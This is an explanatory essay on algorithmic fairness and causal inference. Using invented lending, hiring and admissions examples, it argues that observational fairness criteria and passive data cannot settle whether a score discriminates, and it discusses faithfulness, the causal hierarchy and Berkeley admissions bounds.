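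Equalized odds and expected losses depend only on the joint distribution, so X2 is also the best score satisfying equalized odds in the wealth world. It equals X1 − A there, which is wealth minus a correction for the group.

Three imaginary applicants show how the same records support two stories.

| Applicant | Group (A) | Record (X2 = R~) | Wealth (X1 = R*) | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
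| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Ben | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 27% |
| Cleo | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 95% |

R* ranks Ana above Ben. In the profiling world, Ben has the same record as Ana and ranks lower because of his group. In the wealth world, he ranks lower because he is poorer. R~ ranks Ana and Ben equally but ranks Cleo above Ana. In the profiling world, Cleo has a better record than Ana. In the wealth world, Cleo and Ana are equally rich and equally likely to repay, and Cleo ranks higher only because of the correction for her group.

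### A cutoff at zero

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score above zero. This is the best cutoff for both R* and R~ if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repay, P(Y = 1 \| A) | 88% | 12% |
| Approved using R* | 92% | 8% |
| True positive rate of R* | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate of R* | 50% | 2% |
| Approved using R~ | 76% | 24% |
| True positive rate of R~ | 84% | 84% |
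| False positive rate of R~ | 16% | 16% |

These rates come from the normal distribution. In group 1, R* has a mean of 2 among people who repay, so 98% of them score above zero. It has a mean of 0 among people who default, so half of them score above zero. The group's approval rate is therefore 0.88 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.50, or 92%. In group −1, R* has a mean of 0 among people who repay and −2 among people who default. In both groups, R~ has a mean of 1 among people who repay and −1 among people who default.

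Using R*, the lender refuses half the people in group −1 who would have repaid, but only 2% of those in group 1. In the profiling world, the lender refuses these applicants because others in their group default, while in the wealth world it refuses them because they have less money than the applicants it approves.

Switching from R* to R~ lowers accuracy from 92% to 84% in each group, so the lender makes about twice as many mistakes. The lender would be right 88% of the time if it approved everyone in group 1 and nobody in group −1, so group membership alone predicts repayment better than R~ does. This makes the population rather extreme.

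Since R~ = R* − A, the lender can reproduce the decisions of R~ from R* by using a cutoff of 1 for group 1 and −1 for group −1. A member of group 1 then needs an 88% chance of repaying, while a member of group −1 needs only a 12% chance. The cutoffs are the same in both worlds, but in the profiling world the lender is requiring the same record from everyone, while in the wealth world the lender is requiring more wealth from one group than from the other.

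### The criteria give the same results in both worlds

The following results apply to both the profiling world and the wealth world. The percentages again assume a cutoff at zero. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a weaker form of equalized odds, requires only equal true positive rates. The 80% rule requires the lower approval rate to be more than 80% of the higher one. Feldman and colleagues based this version on a rule of thumb in American law.

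| Criterion | R* | R~ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails (92% and 8%) | Fails (76% and 24%) |
| 80% rule | Fails (ratio of 9%) | Fails (ratio of 32%) |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Holds |
| Equal opportunity | Fails (98% and 50%) | Holds (84% in both) |
| Calibration by group | Holds | Fails |
| Same achievable error rates, if each group can have its own cutoff | Holds | Holds |
| Same score for people with equal X1 | Holds | Fails |
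| Same score for people with equal X2 | Fails | Holds |

R~ is far from calibrated. Among people with R~ = 0, 88% of those in group 1 repay, compared with 12% of those in group −1. R* is calibrated, like any optimal score with access to A. Hardt and colleagues regard calibration as a sign that a score makes full use of the protected attribute, rather than as protection against discrimination.

The last two rows use the features as well as the scores, and their results conflict. Comparing equally rich people makes R* look fair and R~ look biased. Comparing people with the same record does the opposite. Someone who knew that wealth determines repayment would probably prefer the first comparison, while someone who knew that the record reflects a person's true reliability would prefer the second. Both comparisons are easy to calculate, but the reason for choosing one has to come from outside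 the data. Hardt and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that knowing the joint distribution of the features adds little unless one also knows what the features mean or assumes something about their causes.

If an auditor switches from equalized odds to calibration, R* will pass, but in both worlds. Adding more observational criteria does not help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can satisfy every criterion on the list and still differ in some respect it does not cover. A sufficiently dense checklist would overcome that problem, but it still would not separate the profiling world from the wealth world, because their distributions are identical.

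### Which inputs does the optimal score use?

The last step of the proof, which needs more care than the calculations, applies the definition of unresolved discrimination to the two worlds. Kilbertus and colleagues let X1 be the resolving variable. In the wealth world, R* = X1, so the only directed path from A to the score is A → X1 → R*. X1 blocks this path, so R* exhibits no unresolved discrimination. They conclude that R* does exhibit unresolved discrimination in the profiling world.

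That conclusion depends on how the lender's program obtains the score. The equations in the proof set R* = X1 in the profiling world too. If the program reads the column X1, every directed path from A to the score passes through X1 and is blocked there. R* then exhibits no unresolved discrimination in the profiling world either.

The argument works if the program calculates A + X2 instead. The paths A → R* and A → Y → X2 → R* then both avoid X1. This seems to be the intended reading, because the proof first shows that the best predictor in the profiling world depends on A and X2, and only then replaces their sum with X1. Kilbertus and colleagues also say in the caption to their graphs that the unresolved discrimination runs along paths marked in red, and no unblocked path would exist if X1 were the only input.

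But a program that calculates A + X2 also shows unresolved discrimination in the wealth world, because the arrow A → R* exists there. The table gives the result for each combination of score, inputs and resolving variable.

| Score | Inputs | Resolving variable | Unresolved discrimination in the profiling world? | Unresolved discrimination in the wealth world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* | X1 | X1 | No | No |
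| R* | A and X2 | X1 | Yes | Yes |
| R* | X1 | Y | Yes | Yes |
| R~ | X2 | X1 | Yes | Yes |
| R~ | X2 | Y | No | Yes |

For R*, the proof compares a program that reads X1 in the wealth world with a program that reads A and X2 in the profiling world. The two programs give everyone the same score, like the two ways of calculating work experience in the military service example. If the program read only X1 in both worlds, no choice of resolving variable would make it discriminate in one world but not the other. Both graphs would contain the path A → X1 → R*, which only X1 can block, and labelling X1 as resolving would block every other path too.

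The theorem assumes that people have already chosen the resolving variables, so X1 has the same label in both worlds. One could object that nobody would accept X1 as resolving in the profiling world, where it is just the record with the group added in. If the label changed between worlds, the two worlds would get different answers even for a program that reads X1, but that is a different question from the one the theorem addresses.

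The theorem still holds for R* as Kilbertus and colleagues state it. The joint distribution is the same whether a program reads X1 or adds A to X2, so no observational criterion can determine whether its score exhibits unresolved discrimination. But an auditor could settle this by reading the program's code, without learning anything about what causes repayment. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, observe that many intuitions about fairness concern the kind of information behind a prediction. An auditor cannot identify that information from scores and outcomes alone.

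R~ is a stronger example. Kilbertus and colleagues call this part of the proof immediate once one knows that R~ = X2, and Kilbertus kept that wording in the 2021 thesis. But with X1 as the resolving variable, the answer is the same in both worlds, because each has a path from A to R~ that avoids X1: A → Y → X2 → R~ in the profiling world and A → X2 → R~ in the wealth world.

The answers differ if Y is the resolving variable. In the profiling world, the only directed path from A to R~ goes through Y, so R~ exhibits no unresolved discrimination. In the wealth world, Y has no effect on X2, while A affects X2 both directly and through wealth. Neither path goes through Y, so R~ exhibits unresolved discrimination. The program, the resolving variable and the data are the same in both worlds, so reading the code would not help the auditor. R~ satisfies equalized odds in both worlds but satisfies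 its causal analogue only in the profiling world.

The bank's income score from the lending example is an equally strong example for R*. If income is not a resolving variable, whether the score discriminates depends on whether marriage affects income, rather than income affecting marriage or the two only sharing a cause. Theorem 1 therefore holds for both scores even when the auditor can read the code, but the proof for R* needs a different pair of models.

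The profiling world and the wealth world also agree on more than the observed data. Nothing causes A in either graph, so intervening on A has the same result as conditioning on it:

P(R* > 0 | do(A = 1)) = P(R* > 0 | A = 1) = 92%.

The corresponding figure for A = −1 is 8%. An auditor who knows that A has no causes, observed or unobserved, can therefore calculate its total effect on approvals, which is 84 percentage points in both worlds. The data do not show which causal paths produce this effect, and a definition of discrimination that accepts some paths and rejects others requires that information.

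### What the criteria are good for

In both worlds, the true positive rates are 98% and 50%, and people in group −1 who would have repaid are denied loans because of this gap. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues that statistical criteria are valuable because they can measure such a disparity without a full account of how it arose, but that this also limits the claims about fairness they can support. In the example, an investigator would still need to find out whether wealth affects repayment or is only correlated with it.

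Hardt and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about their own criterion, equalized odds, when they introduced it. Checking a score against equalized odds, or any other measure of this kind, cannot prove that the score is fair or unfair. They recommend such measures for finding and quantifying possible problems, and they believe that resolving those problems requires a substantial investigation of the field in which the score is used.

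## Whether the result depends on a special example

The profiling world and the wealth world produce the same data only because their equations use carefully chosen numbers. If the theorem depended on such populations, an auditor could object that real borrowers aren't like this and go back to relying on the data. In technical terms, the objection is that the two worlds violate faithfulness.

### Independences that the graphs do not explain

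A causal graph implies that some variables are independent given others. If no arrow joins two variables, they can be associated only along paths through other variables. Conditioning on a variable along a path blocks that path, unless two arrows on the path point into the variable, as with X1 in A → X1 ← X2. Such a path is already blocked, and conditioning on X1, or on something X1 influences, opens it.

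Markov equivalent graphs imply exactly the same independences, so no test of independence can separate them. A distribution is faithful to a graph if it contains only the independences that the graph implies. The profiling graph and the wealth graph are not Markov equivalent, as Kilbertus and colleagues point out themselves. The data the two worlds share contain all four of these independences:

| Independence in the data | Implied by the profiling graph? | Implied by the wealth graph? |
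|---|---|---|
| A and X2, given Y | Yes | No |
| X1 and Y, given A and X2 | Yes | No |
| A and Y, given X1 | No | Yes |
| X2 and Y, given X1 | No | Yes |

The data are therefore unfaithful to both graphs. In the wealth world, A and X2 are independent given Y only because two influences cancel. Among people who repay, average wealth is 2 in group 1 and 0 in group −1. The equation X2 = X1 − A then subtracts 1 in group 1 and adds 1 in group −1, so X2 averages 1 in both groups.

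In the profiling world, the effects of group and record similarly cancel out among people with equal X1. Being in group 1 rather than group −1 multiplies a person's odds of repaying by about 55 (e^4). But a member of group 1 with the same X1 must have a record two points lower, which divides the odds by the same factor.

Small changes destroy these balances. Suppose that in the wealth world X2 = X1 − 0.95A. The average record among people who repay is then 1.05 in group 1 and 0.95 in group −1. An auditor with enough data could detect the difference and rule out the profiling graph.

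The equation X1 = A + X2 is also suspicious because it holds exactly for every borrower. An analyst would notice this within a few rows and could infer that one of the three columns may have been computed from the other two, but not which one.

The exact equation also means that no graph of these four variables can be faithful to the data. In a faithful distribution, two variables joined by an arrow remain dependent whatever else one conditions on. But Y is independent of A given X1, of X2 given X1, and of X1 given A and X2. A faithful graph would therefore have no arrows into or out of Y, which is impossible because Y depends on the other three variables.

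An analyst who still wants to assume faithfulness has to drop a column, and the conclusion depends on which column they drop. Dropping X2 leaves only the independence between A and Y given X1, which puts wealth between group and repayment. Dropping X1 instead leaves only the independence between A and X2 given Y, which puts repayment between group and record. Each conclusion is correct in only one of the two worlds.

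### Why an optimal score looks like the only cause of the outcome

Kilbertus and colleagues accept that observational data can reveal unresolved discrimination under established conditions, including faithfulness. But they argue that violations of faithfulness are "by no means pathological" and arise naturally when people design predictors.

The paper's own repair for proxy discrimination works by cancelling one influence with another. Suppose interviewers mark applicants with foreign-sounding names three points too low, and the employer adds three points to correct this. Among applicants of the same national origin, the name and the corrected score are then independent, even though the name influences the score both directly, through the added points, and indirectly, through the interviewers' mark. Imposing equalized odds or demographic parity on a score may create the same kind of cancellation.

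This weakens the usual argument for faithfulness, which *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) describes as perhaps the most powerful and frequently used one. In the standard Gaussian and multinomial models, for any given graph, the parameter values that produce unfaithful distributions have measure zero. Someone whose uncertainty about the parameters is spread smoothly over the possible values should therefore give those values probability zero. That is reasonable if nature sets each coefficient without regard to the others, but a designer who picks a coefficient to make two influences cancel is not drawing it from a smooth distribution.

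Optimization can violate faithfulness even when nobody is trying to make effects cancel. Let Y be 1 or 0 and let R* be the probability P(Y = 1 | X, A). People with the same R* have the same chance that Y = 1 whatever their group, which is why an optimal score is calibrated. Since Y has only two values, that chance determines its whole distribution, so Y is independent of A given R*. For the same reason, the features add no information about Y once R* is known. Hardt and colleagues use this step to prove that the best score under equalized odds can be built from R* and A. If Y had three or more values, the score would have to list the probability of each one.

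The argument does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. If 70% of group 1 and 40% of group −1 repay in the profiling world, a member of group 1 with a record of 0 has a 70% chance of repaying, and a member of group −1 needs a record of about 0.63 to have the same chance. The optimal score is 70% for both, and among all people with that score, knowing the group doesn't help to predict who repays. The graph does not imply this independence, because it contains the arrow A → Y. The independence comes from fitting the score to the data, and would hold for any other pair of repayment rates.

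A second model can now produce the same joint distribution of A, R* and Y:

- A has the same distribution as before.
- W is a feature drawn from the distribution that R* has in the person's group.
- Y is 1 with probability W, and otherwise 0.
- The score is R* = W.

In the first model, the lender gives people with the same record different scores because of their group, A. In the second, the graph is A → W → Y, with an arrow from W to the score. W is a fact about each person that determines the chance of repaying. It is the only direct cause of Y, and the score is its value. If people accept W as a resolving variable, the second score exhibits no unresolved discrimination, while the first does because it uses A directly.

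Such a second model exists for every distribution with a yes-or-no outcome. An auditor who sees only groups, scores and outcomes therefore cannot tell from a score's optimality whether it reflects a single cause of repayment or a mixture of group membership and other evidence. Assuming faithfulness would favour the second model even when the first is true, because only the second implies that Y is independent of A given the score.

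### What recording the features changes

Most auditors would also want to see the features, X. The second model can reproduce them if we draw X from its distribution among people with the same A and W. This works because Y is independent of X once W is known. The second model then matches the entire joint distribution of A, X, Y and R*.

But this model is harder to believe. In the population with repayment rates of 70% and 40%, the auditor has columns for A, X2 and Y, but not for W. The second model requires an unrecorded W that influences both the record and repayment, yet can be calculated exactly from A and X2. It also makes A and X2 independent given Y only because effects cancel, whereas the chain A → Y → X2 implies that independence. An auditor who assumes faithfulness for the recorded columns would correctly reject the second model.

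The derivation proves that a test using only A, Y and R cannot show whether an optimal predictor discriminates. It shows that a rival explanation always exists even when a test also uses the features, but not that this explanation is plausible.

The example in the proof avoids part of this difficulty because W is one of the recorded features, X1. The example looks less contrived if some of the features are themselves scores, since lenders often buy credit scores from other companies and use them as inputs. Each world then consists of a faithful process and one calculated score. In the profiling world, A, Y and X2 form the ordinary chain A → Y → X2, and X1 = A + X2 is the score a company would sell if it had used group membership to predict repayment as well as possible. In the wealth world, A, X1 and Y form the ordinary chain A → X1 → Y, and X2 = X1 − A is the score of a company that had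 imposed equalized odds.

This defence fails if the auditor knows what the columns are. An auditor who knew that X1 contained balances from bank statements, rather than a purchased score, would have good reason to doubt the profiling world. That knowledge comes from outside the joint distribution, though, so it does not contradict the theorem.

For the optimal score, the lending example provides a simpler answer. If income is not a resolving variable, the income score discriminates under the graph A → X → Y but not under A ← X → Y. Both graphs imply only that A and Y are independent given X, so they are Markov equivalent. The lending table contains that independence and no other, so it is faithful to both graphs. The theorem's claim about R* therefore holds even if every distribution is faithful.

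This answer works only for attributes that a feature could influence. Income may affect whether someone marries, but it does not affect where they were born, so the auditor can rule out the reversed arrow for many protected attributes. The answer also does not cover R~, the best score under equalized odds. In the lending example, any score that satisfies equalized odds and is not useless must differ between married and unmarried people with the same income, so it has a direct arrow from A and exhibits unresolved discrimination in both models. The published proof for R~ still relies on an unfaithful distribution.

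### The causal hierarchy theorem

A general theorem addresses whether the gap between data and causes appears only in contrived examples. Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers. The first concerns what we would observe, such as the share of married people who have high incomes. The second concerns interventions, such as the share of people who would have high incomes if everyone were married. The third concerns what would have happened to particular people had things been different. Whether a predictor is counterfactually fair is a question of this third kind.

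For a given causal model, a layer collapses into a lower one if every model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all models, no layer collapses. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

The second layer sometimes fully determines the third. For example, if a fair coin determines X and Y copies X, experiments can answer every question about what would have happened. But the first layer never fully determines the second, and this is the case that matters most to an auditor with passive data. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every model, there is another model with the same joint distribution but different answers about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling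 and Icard, 2021) states the same result and extends the framework to infinitely many variables.

The construction is short. If the recorded variables depend on one another, one can let a single hidden variable produce all of them, so that none influences any other. If they are independent, one can hide an influence where the data never show it. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example about a medical treatment, which two fair coin tosses per patient can illustrate:

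- Patients take the treatment if their two coins match.
- Patients whose first coin shows heads recover, with or without the treatment.
- Patients with tails and then heads would recover if they took the treatment, but their coins don't match, so they never take it.

In the data, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, just as they would if the treatment had no effect. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

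This theorem is compatible with the argument that unfaithful distributions have measure zero, because the two results cover different sets of models. The argument for faithfulness, which suggests that an analyst can almost always learn something about causes from data, fixes one graph and varies its parameters. The hierarchy theorem covers all models with the same recorded variables, whatever their graphs, including models with hidden common causes. Across that larger set, it suggests that data are never enough to answer every question about interventions. Even where faithfulness holds, an analyst can identify only a class of Markov equivalent graphs, such as the two lending graphs, which imply different effects of interventions.

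Bareinboim and colleagues note that much of their field consists of proofs that particular causal questions can be answered by combining the data with a graph or an assumption such as faithfulness. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025), summarize the theorem with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". They add that researchers can answer more questions with models that make stronger assumptions, but that these models are harder to refute by experiment.

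Ibeling and Icard observe that researchers justify some of those assumptions with expert knowledge, and others on the ground that they exclude only a negligible set of possibilities. They find the second justification incomplete, because sets can be small in different senses and researchers need a reason to exclude one rather than another. They also prove that if an assumption is strong enough to let an auditor answer every third-layer question from observations and experiments, it cannot be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments.

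### When independence is only approximate

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the joint distribution exactly. With a finite sample, the auditor has to test whether variables are independent, and the test can miss a weak dependence. Ibeling and Icard note that data can verify a conditional dependence, because some test will eventually detect it as the sample grows while keeping the rate of false alarms below a fixed level. Data cannot verify exact independence this way, since a dependence can always be too small for the sample to reveal.

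When X2 = X1 − 0.95A, the wealth world is faithful enough to distinguish the graphs, but the gap of 0.1 between the groups' average records is small compared with the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 borrowers, a standard test at the 5% level that combines repayers and defaulters would detect the gap only about 18% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 7,500 borrowers, or about 187,000 if the coefficient were 0.99.

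So an auditor who assumes faithfulness cannot say in advance how much data will be enough, because that depends on how close the population is to violating the assumption. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* considers a stronger assumption, strong faithfulness, which requires any dependence that the graph allows to exceed some fixed threshold and so excludes near-violations as well as exact ones. However small the threshold, a method can then guarantee a low error rate at a given sample size for every distribution that meets the assumption. The paper argues that without substantial background knowledge, such a guarantee also requires something close to this assumption.

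The measure-zero argument does not support the stronger assumption. Exact violations have no volume because they lie on surfaces in the space of possible coefficients, but near-violations fill a band on either side of each surface, and these bands do have volume. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) calculates lower bounds on the volume of these bands in linear models.

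The profiling graph gives an idea of how common near-violations are. Its four arrows form a ring if one ignores their directions. Consider a linear model on such a ring, with each coefficient drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a threshold of 0.1. Each coefficient has a 10% chance of being within 0.1 of zero, so the chance that at least one of the four is that weak is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. Cancellations between different routes raise the chance of a near-violation further. In the simulations in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, the volume of near-violations grew significantly as the graphs acquired more cycles of this kind.

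How badly a near-violation misleads an auditor depends on its cause. If a single arrow is weak, missing it changes the answer under the definition of unresolved discrimination, which depends only on whether a path exists, but the overlooked influence is small. Cancellation can hide a large influence. In the altered wealth world, an auditor who fails to detect the gap of 0.1 would conclude that there is no arrow from A to X2, although that arrow has a coefficient of −0.95 and moves the two groups' records apart by 1.9. Kilbertus and colleagues cite a 2014 example by Cornia and Mooij in which the error in the estimated causal effect can be arbitrarily large when an independence test misses a dependence.

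## Hidden common causes and what data can refute

A feature might influence the protected attribute, as income might influence whether someone marries. Even when no feature could, an unrecorded variable may influence both a feature and the protected attribute, which makes the auditor's question just as hard to answer.

### Religion, income and region

In an invented population of borrowers, A is one of two religions, coded 0 or 1, and X is income band, either high (1) or low (0). Each variable is 1 for half the population, and the two are equal for 80% of people. Borrowers in the high band repay with probability 0.9 and those in the low band with probability 0.3, whatever their religion, so the optimal score uses income alone.

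In the hiring world, employers favour one religion, so the graph is A → X → Y:

- A is 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0.
- X equals A with probability 0.8.
- Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if X = 1, and with probability 0.3 if X = 0.

In the region world, employers don't care about religion. One region is richer than the other and also has a different majority religion. The graph is A ← U → X → Y, where nobody has recorded the region U:

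- U is 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0.
- A equals U with probability 0.9.
- X equals U with probability 0.875, whatever A is.
- Y depends on X exactly as in the hiring world.

Religion and income agree in the region world if both match the region or neither does, which has probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. The eight cells of the data table are therefore the same in both worlds.

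| Share in the high income band | Hiring world | Region world |
|---|---|---|
| Among people with A = 1, as observed | 80% | 80% |
| Among people with A = 0, as observed | 20% | 20% |
| If everyone had A = 1, do(A = 1) | 80% | 50% |
| If everyone had A = 0, do(A = 0) | 20% | 50% |

Changing people's religion changes the share with high incomes, and so with high scores, by 60 percentage points in the hiring world but not at all in the region world. If income is not a resolving variable, the score exhibits unresolved discrimination only in the hiring world. The program reads the same income column in both worlds, so its code would not help the auditor tell them apart.

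Many other choices of numbers would also produce this match. For religion and income, the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree is 0.6. In the region world, this difference is the product of the differences for the two links, 0.8 × 0.75. Infinitely many other pairs of links also give 0.6, and if religion and income agreed for 83% of people instead of 80%, slightly stronger links would reproduce that. Assuming faithfulness doesn't distinguish the two graphs either, because the only independence in the data is between A and Y given X, and both graphs imply it.

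Recording each person's region would not by itself show whether religion affects income. In the region world, the new column would show that religion and income are independent among people from the same region. But this would also be true if religion influenced where people live and the region then influenced their income (A → U → X). In that case, with the same probabilities of matching, changing people's religion would again move the share with high incomes by 60 points. Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, use this pair of graphs, a fork and a chain, as their example of models that no amount of data can distinguish. An auditor could not tell from the frequencies in the column that it gave each person's region of birth, but one who knew this could rule out the chain, since adults cannot choose where they were born.

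### Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley study

A hidden common cause of this kind is hard to imagine when A is sex, because hardly anything in a person's background determines it. If sex shares no causes with admission, the overall admission rates at Berkeley give the total effect of sex. But it is harder to find out how much of that effect bypasses department choice because, as Kruskal objected to Bickel, an unrecorded variable may influence both the department people choose and the decision they receive.

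Their exchange appeared in a 1977 book, *Statistics and Public Policy*. Bhadane and colleagues recount that Kruskal gave an example in which a factor such as the applicant's state of residence makes comparisons within departments misleading. They add that technical skills could have the same effect. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that comparing men and women within departments makes sense only because we understand that department choice affects admission and is not just correlated with it. Kruskal's objection applies even when department choice does affect admission.

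The problem arises from the path A → X ← U → R, where A is gender, X is the department, U is the hidden variable (here, preparation) and R is the decision. Comparing people within a department conditions on X, which opens this path. Suppose men and women are equally well prepared overall, but women apply to a mathematical department only if they are very well prepared, while men apply regardless. The women who apply there will then be better prepared, on average, than the men.

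In the next table, the last row gives the actual admission rates in two of Berkeley's largest departments. The other rows are invented.

| | Department 1, men | Department 1, women | Department 4, men | Department 4, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who are well prepared | 30% | 80% | 43% | 83% |
| Admission rate if well prepared | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Admission rate otherwise | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
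| Overall admission rate | 62% | 82% | 33% | 35% |

In this story, department 1 ignores sex but admits women at a rate 20 points higher than men. Department 4 admits women at a rate 10 points lower than equally prepared men, but its overall rates for women and men look almost equal.

The controlled direct effect avoids this problem. It compares what would happen if every applicant applied to the same department, first with everyone marked as male and then with everyone marked as female, so the applicants' preparation is the same in both cases.

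Pearl and Mackenzie write that Kruskal called the problem "perhaps insoluble" and that causal methods have since solved it. If the university had recorded preparation, and nothing else influenced both department choice and admission, one could compare equally prepared men and women in department 4 and find the 10-point gap. But Bhadane and colleagues point out that Pearl's own treatment of Berkeley assumes the common causes are observed, and the direct effect is not identifiable if they are not.

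The objection matters most for human decisions, because a committee reads letters and essays that are not recorded in the data. A computer program responds only to its inputs, so if the auditor has recorded all of them, a hidden variable can affect the score only through those recorded inputs. Hidden variables can still connect the protected attribute to the inputs, as region does in the religion example.

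### What a hidden common cause cannot explain

Bhadane and colleagues examined what the Berkeley data can show if such a hidden variable may exist. They make three causal assumptions:

- Sex comes before department choice, which comes before the decision, so no arrow runs backwards.
- No hidden variable influences both sex and department choice, or both sex and the decision.
- The way applicants came to be in the data does not distort the relationships between the variables.

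Otherwise, hidden variables may influence department choice and admission with any strength, and the equations can have any form.

Under these assumptions, if sex has no direct effect on the decision, it is what statisticians call an instrument for department choice. Pearl and Mackenzie describe a more familiar kind of instrument from medicine, in a trial of a cholesterol drug begun in 1973. Researchers randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, but some patients did not take what they were given. Patients who skip their pills may differ in health from those who take them. The assignment is still a useful instrument if it influences health only through the drug patients actually take. Researchers in such a trial assume that the assignment has no direct effect, whereas Bhadane and colleagues test the corresponding claim about sex.

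Their test uses an inequality that Pearl published in 1995. Let A = 1 for men and 0 for women, and R = 1 for admission. If sex has no direct effect, then for every department d

P(X = d, R = 1 | A = 0) + P(X = d, R = 0 | A = 1) ≤ 1,

and the same holds with men and women exchanged.

If sex has no direct effect, whether department d would admit an applicant who applied there depends only on hidden characteristics, which are equally common among men and women by assumption. The share of people the department would admit if they applied, q, is therefore the same for both sexes. The women who applied to d and were admitted belong to this share, so they make up at most q of all women. The men who applied to d and were rejected belong to the remaining share, so they make up at most 1 − q of all men. The two proportions therefore add up to at most 1.

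Now suppose that 70% of all women applied to department 1 and got in, while 60% of all men applied to it and were rejected:

P(X = 1, R = 1 | A = 0) + P(X = 1, R = 0 | A = 1) = 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3.

If everyone applied to department 1, it would admit at least 70% of the women, because it has already admitted that many. It would admit at most 40% of the men, because it has already rejected the other 60%. Being male therefore lowers the chance of admission there by at least 30 percentage points. No difference in preparation, state of residence or anything else that influences both choice of department and admission could account for this.

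The same reasoning gives limits for any data. The direct effect of being male in department d is at least

P(X = d, R = 1 | A = 1) + P(X = d, R = 0 | A = 0) − 1

and at most

1 − P(X = d, R = 0 | A = 1) − P(X = d, R = 1 | A = 0).

Bhadane and colleagues credit these limits to a 2008 paper by Cai and others, and show that requiring zero to lie between the limits in every department gives exactly the instrumental-variable inequalities.

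Bhadane and colleagues prove that no test using only sex, department and decision can detect discrimination that the inequalities miss. For two sexes, two possible decisions and any finite number of departments, every joint distribution that satisfies the inequalities can be produced by some model without a direct effect. Previously, this was known only for two departments.

The proof starts with simple populations in which all applicants of the same sex apply to the same department and receive the same decision. A committee that ignores sex can produce any of these populations except those where women and men apply to the same department and get different decisions. Every distribution that satisfies the inequalities is a mixture of the populations that such a committee can produce. A model without a direct effect can therefore reproduce any such distribution by letting a hidden variable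 determine which of those populations each applicant belongs to.

### The test on Berkeley's six largest departments

Bhadane and colleagues applied the inequalities to the six largest departments, which give 24 combinations of department, sex and decision. They began with a flat prior, which treats all possible sets of 24 probabilities as equally plausible, and updated it with the counts. They then drew a million sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and checked each one. None violated the inequalities, and changing the prior made no difference. They concluded that the evidence that the inequalities hold is very strong, and that the fairness of the admissions is therefore "undecidable" from these data.

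The conclusion is correct, but the test could hardly have led to a different one, because the two proportions in the inequality can't add up to more than the share of women who applied to the department plus the share of men who did. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reprints the counts for the 2,691 men and 1,835 women who applied to these departments, which are enough to calculate both the inequalities and the limits on the direct effect.

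| Department | Share of men who applied there | Share of women who applied there | Larger of the two sums (limit: 1) | Possible direct effect of being male, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 6% | 0.20 | −80 to +84 |
| 2 | 21% | 1% | 0.14 | −86 to +91 |
| 3 | 12% | 32% | 0.26 | −74 to +81 |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 0.18 | −82 to +82 |
| 5 | 7% | 21% | 0.18 | −82 to +90 |
| 6 | 14% | 19% | 0.18 | −82 to +86 |

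Department 3 comes closest to a possible violation, but the share of men who applied there and the share of women who did add up to only 0.44. Even if the department had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been 0.44, and the data would still have passed. The million samples therefore provide no evidence about how the committees behaved.

The test becomes weaker as the number of departments grows. For each department, the test adds the share of men who applied there to the share of women who did. These sums total 200% over all departments, so at most one department can exceed 100%. To do so, one of Berkeley's 101 departments would have had to attract an enormous share of all applicants. Combining departments into larger groups would not help, because sex could then influence admission through the choice of department within a group. The test is most useful when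 the intermediate variable has only two or three values.

A model without a direct effect of sex can explain even a department that admits every man and no woman. If few people of either sex apply there, the people who would apply if they were men and the people who would apply if they were women may not overlap at all. A hidden trait could distinguish the two groups, and the committee could select on that trait without looking at sex. Among the department's actual applicants, the trait would then coincide exactly with sex. Few people would find this explanation believable or think it excused the committee. The actual rates at Berkeley don't require anything so extreme, since an ordinary difference in preparation could explain the 20-point gap in department 1.

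Bhadane and colleagues also tested data on 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university, where 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women graduated cum laude. Unlike at Berkeley, the gap remains among students in the same field. If no hidden variable influenced both field and distinction, this would show a direct effect of sex. When they allowed for such variables, they again found no violation in a million samples and called the case undecidable. This test was also very weak, because distinctions were so rare that a violation would have required more than 93% of the men or of the women to be in a single field.

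### Refutation without confirmation

A violation of the inequality refutes the claim that sex has no direct effect, given the assumptions. Satisfying it does not confirm the claim. The distance between the lower and upper limits on the direct effect in department d is

2 − P(X = d | A = 1) − P(X = d | A = 0),

which is zero only if every man and every woman applies to that department. As long as anyone applies elsewhere, limits that include zero also include other values, and more applicants with the same pattern of choices would not bring the limits closer together. The limits are wide because most people never applied to department d, and the data contain nothing about how it would have treated them.

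Even a direct effect of zero on every department's admission rate would not prove that sex plays no role. Bhadane and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin for each applicant. One department admits women whose coin shows heads and men whose coin shows tails, and the other department does the reverse. Each department admits half of its applicants of each sex, so changing everyone's sex would leave its admission rate at 50% but reverse the decision for every applicant.

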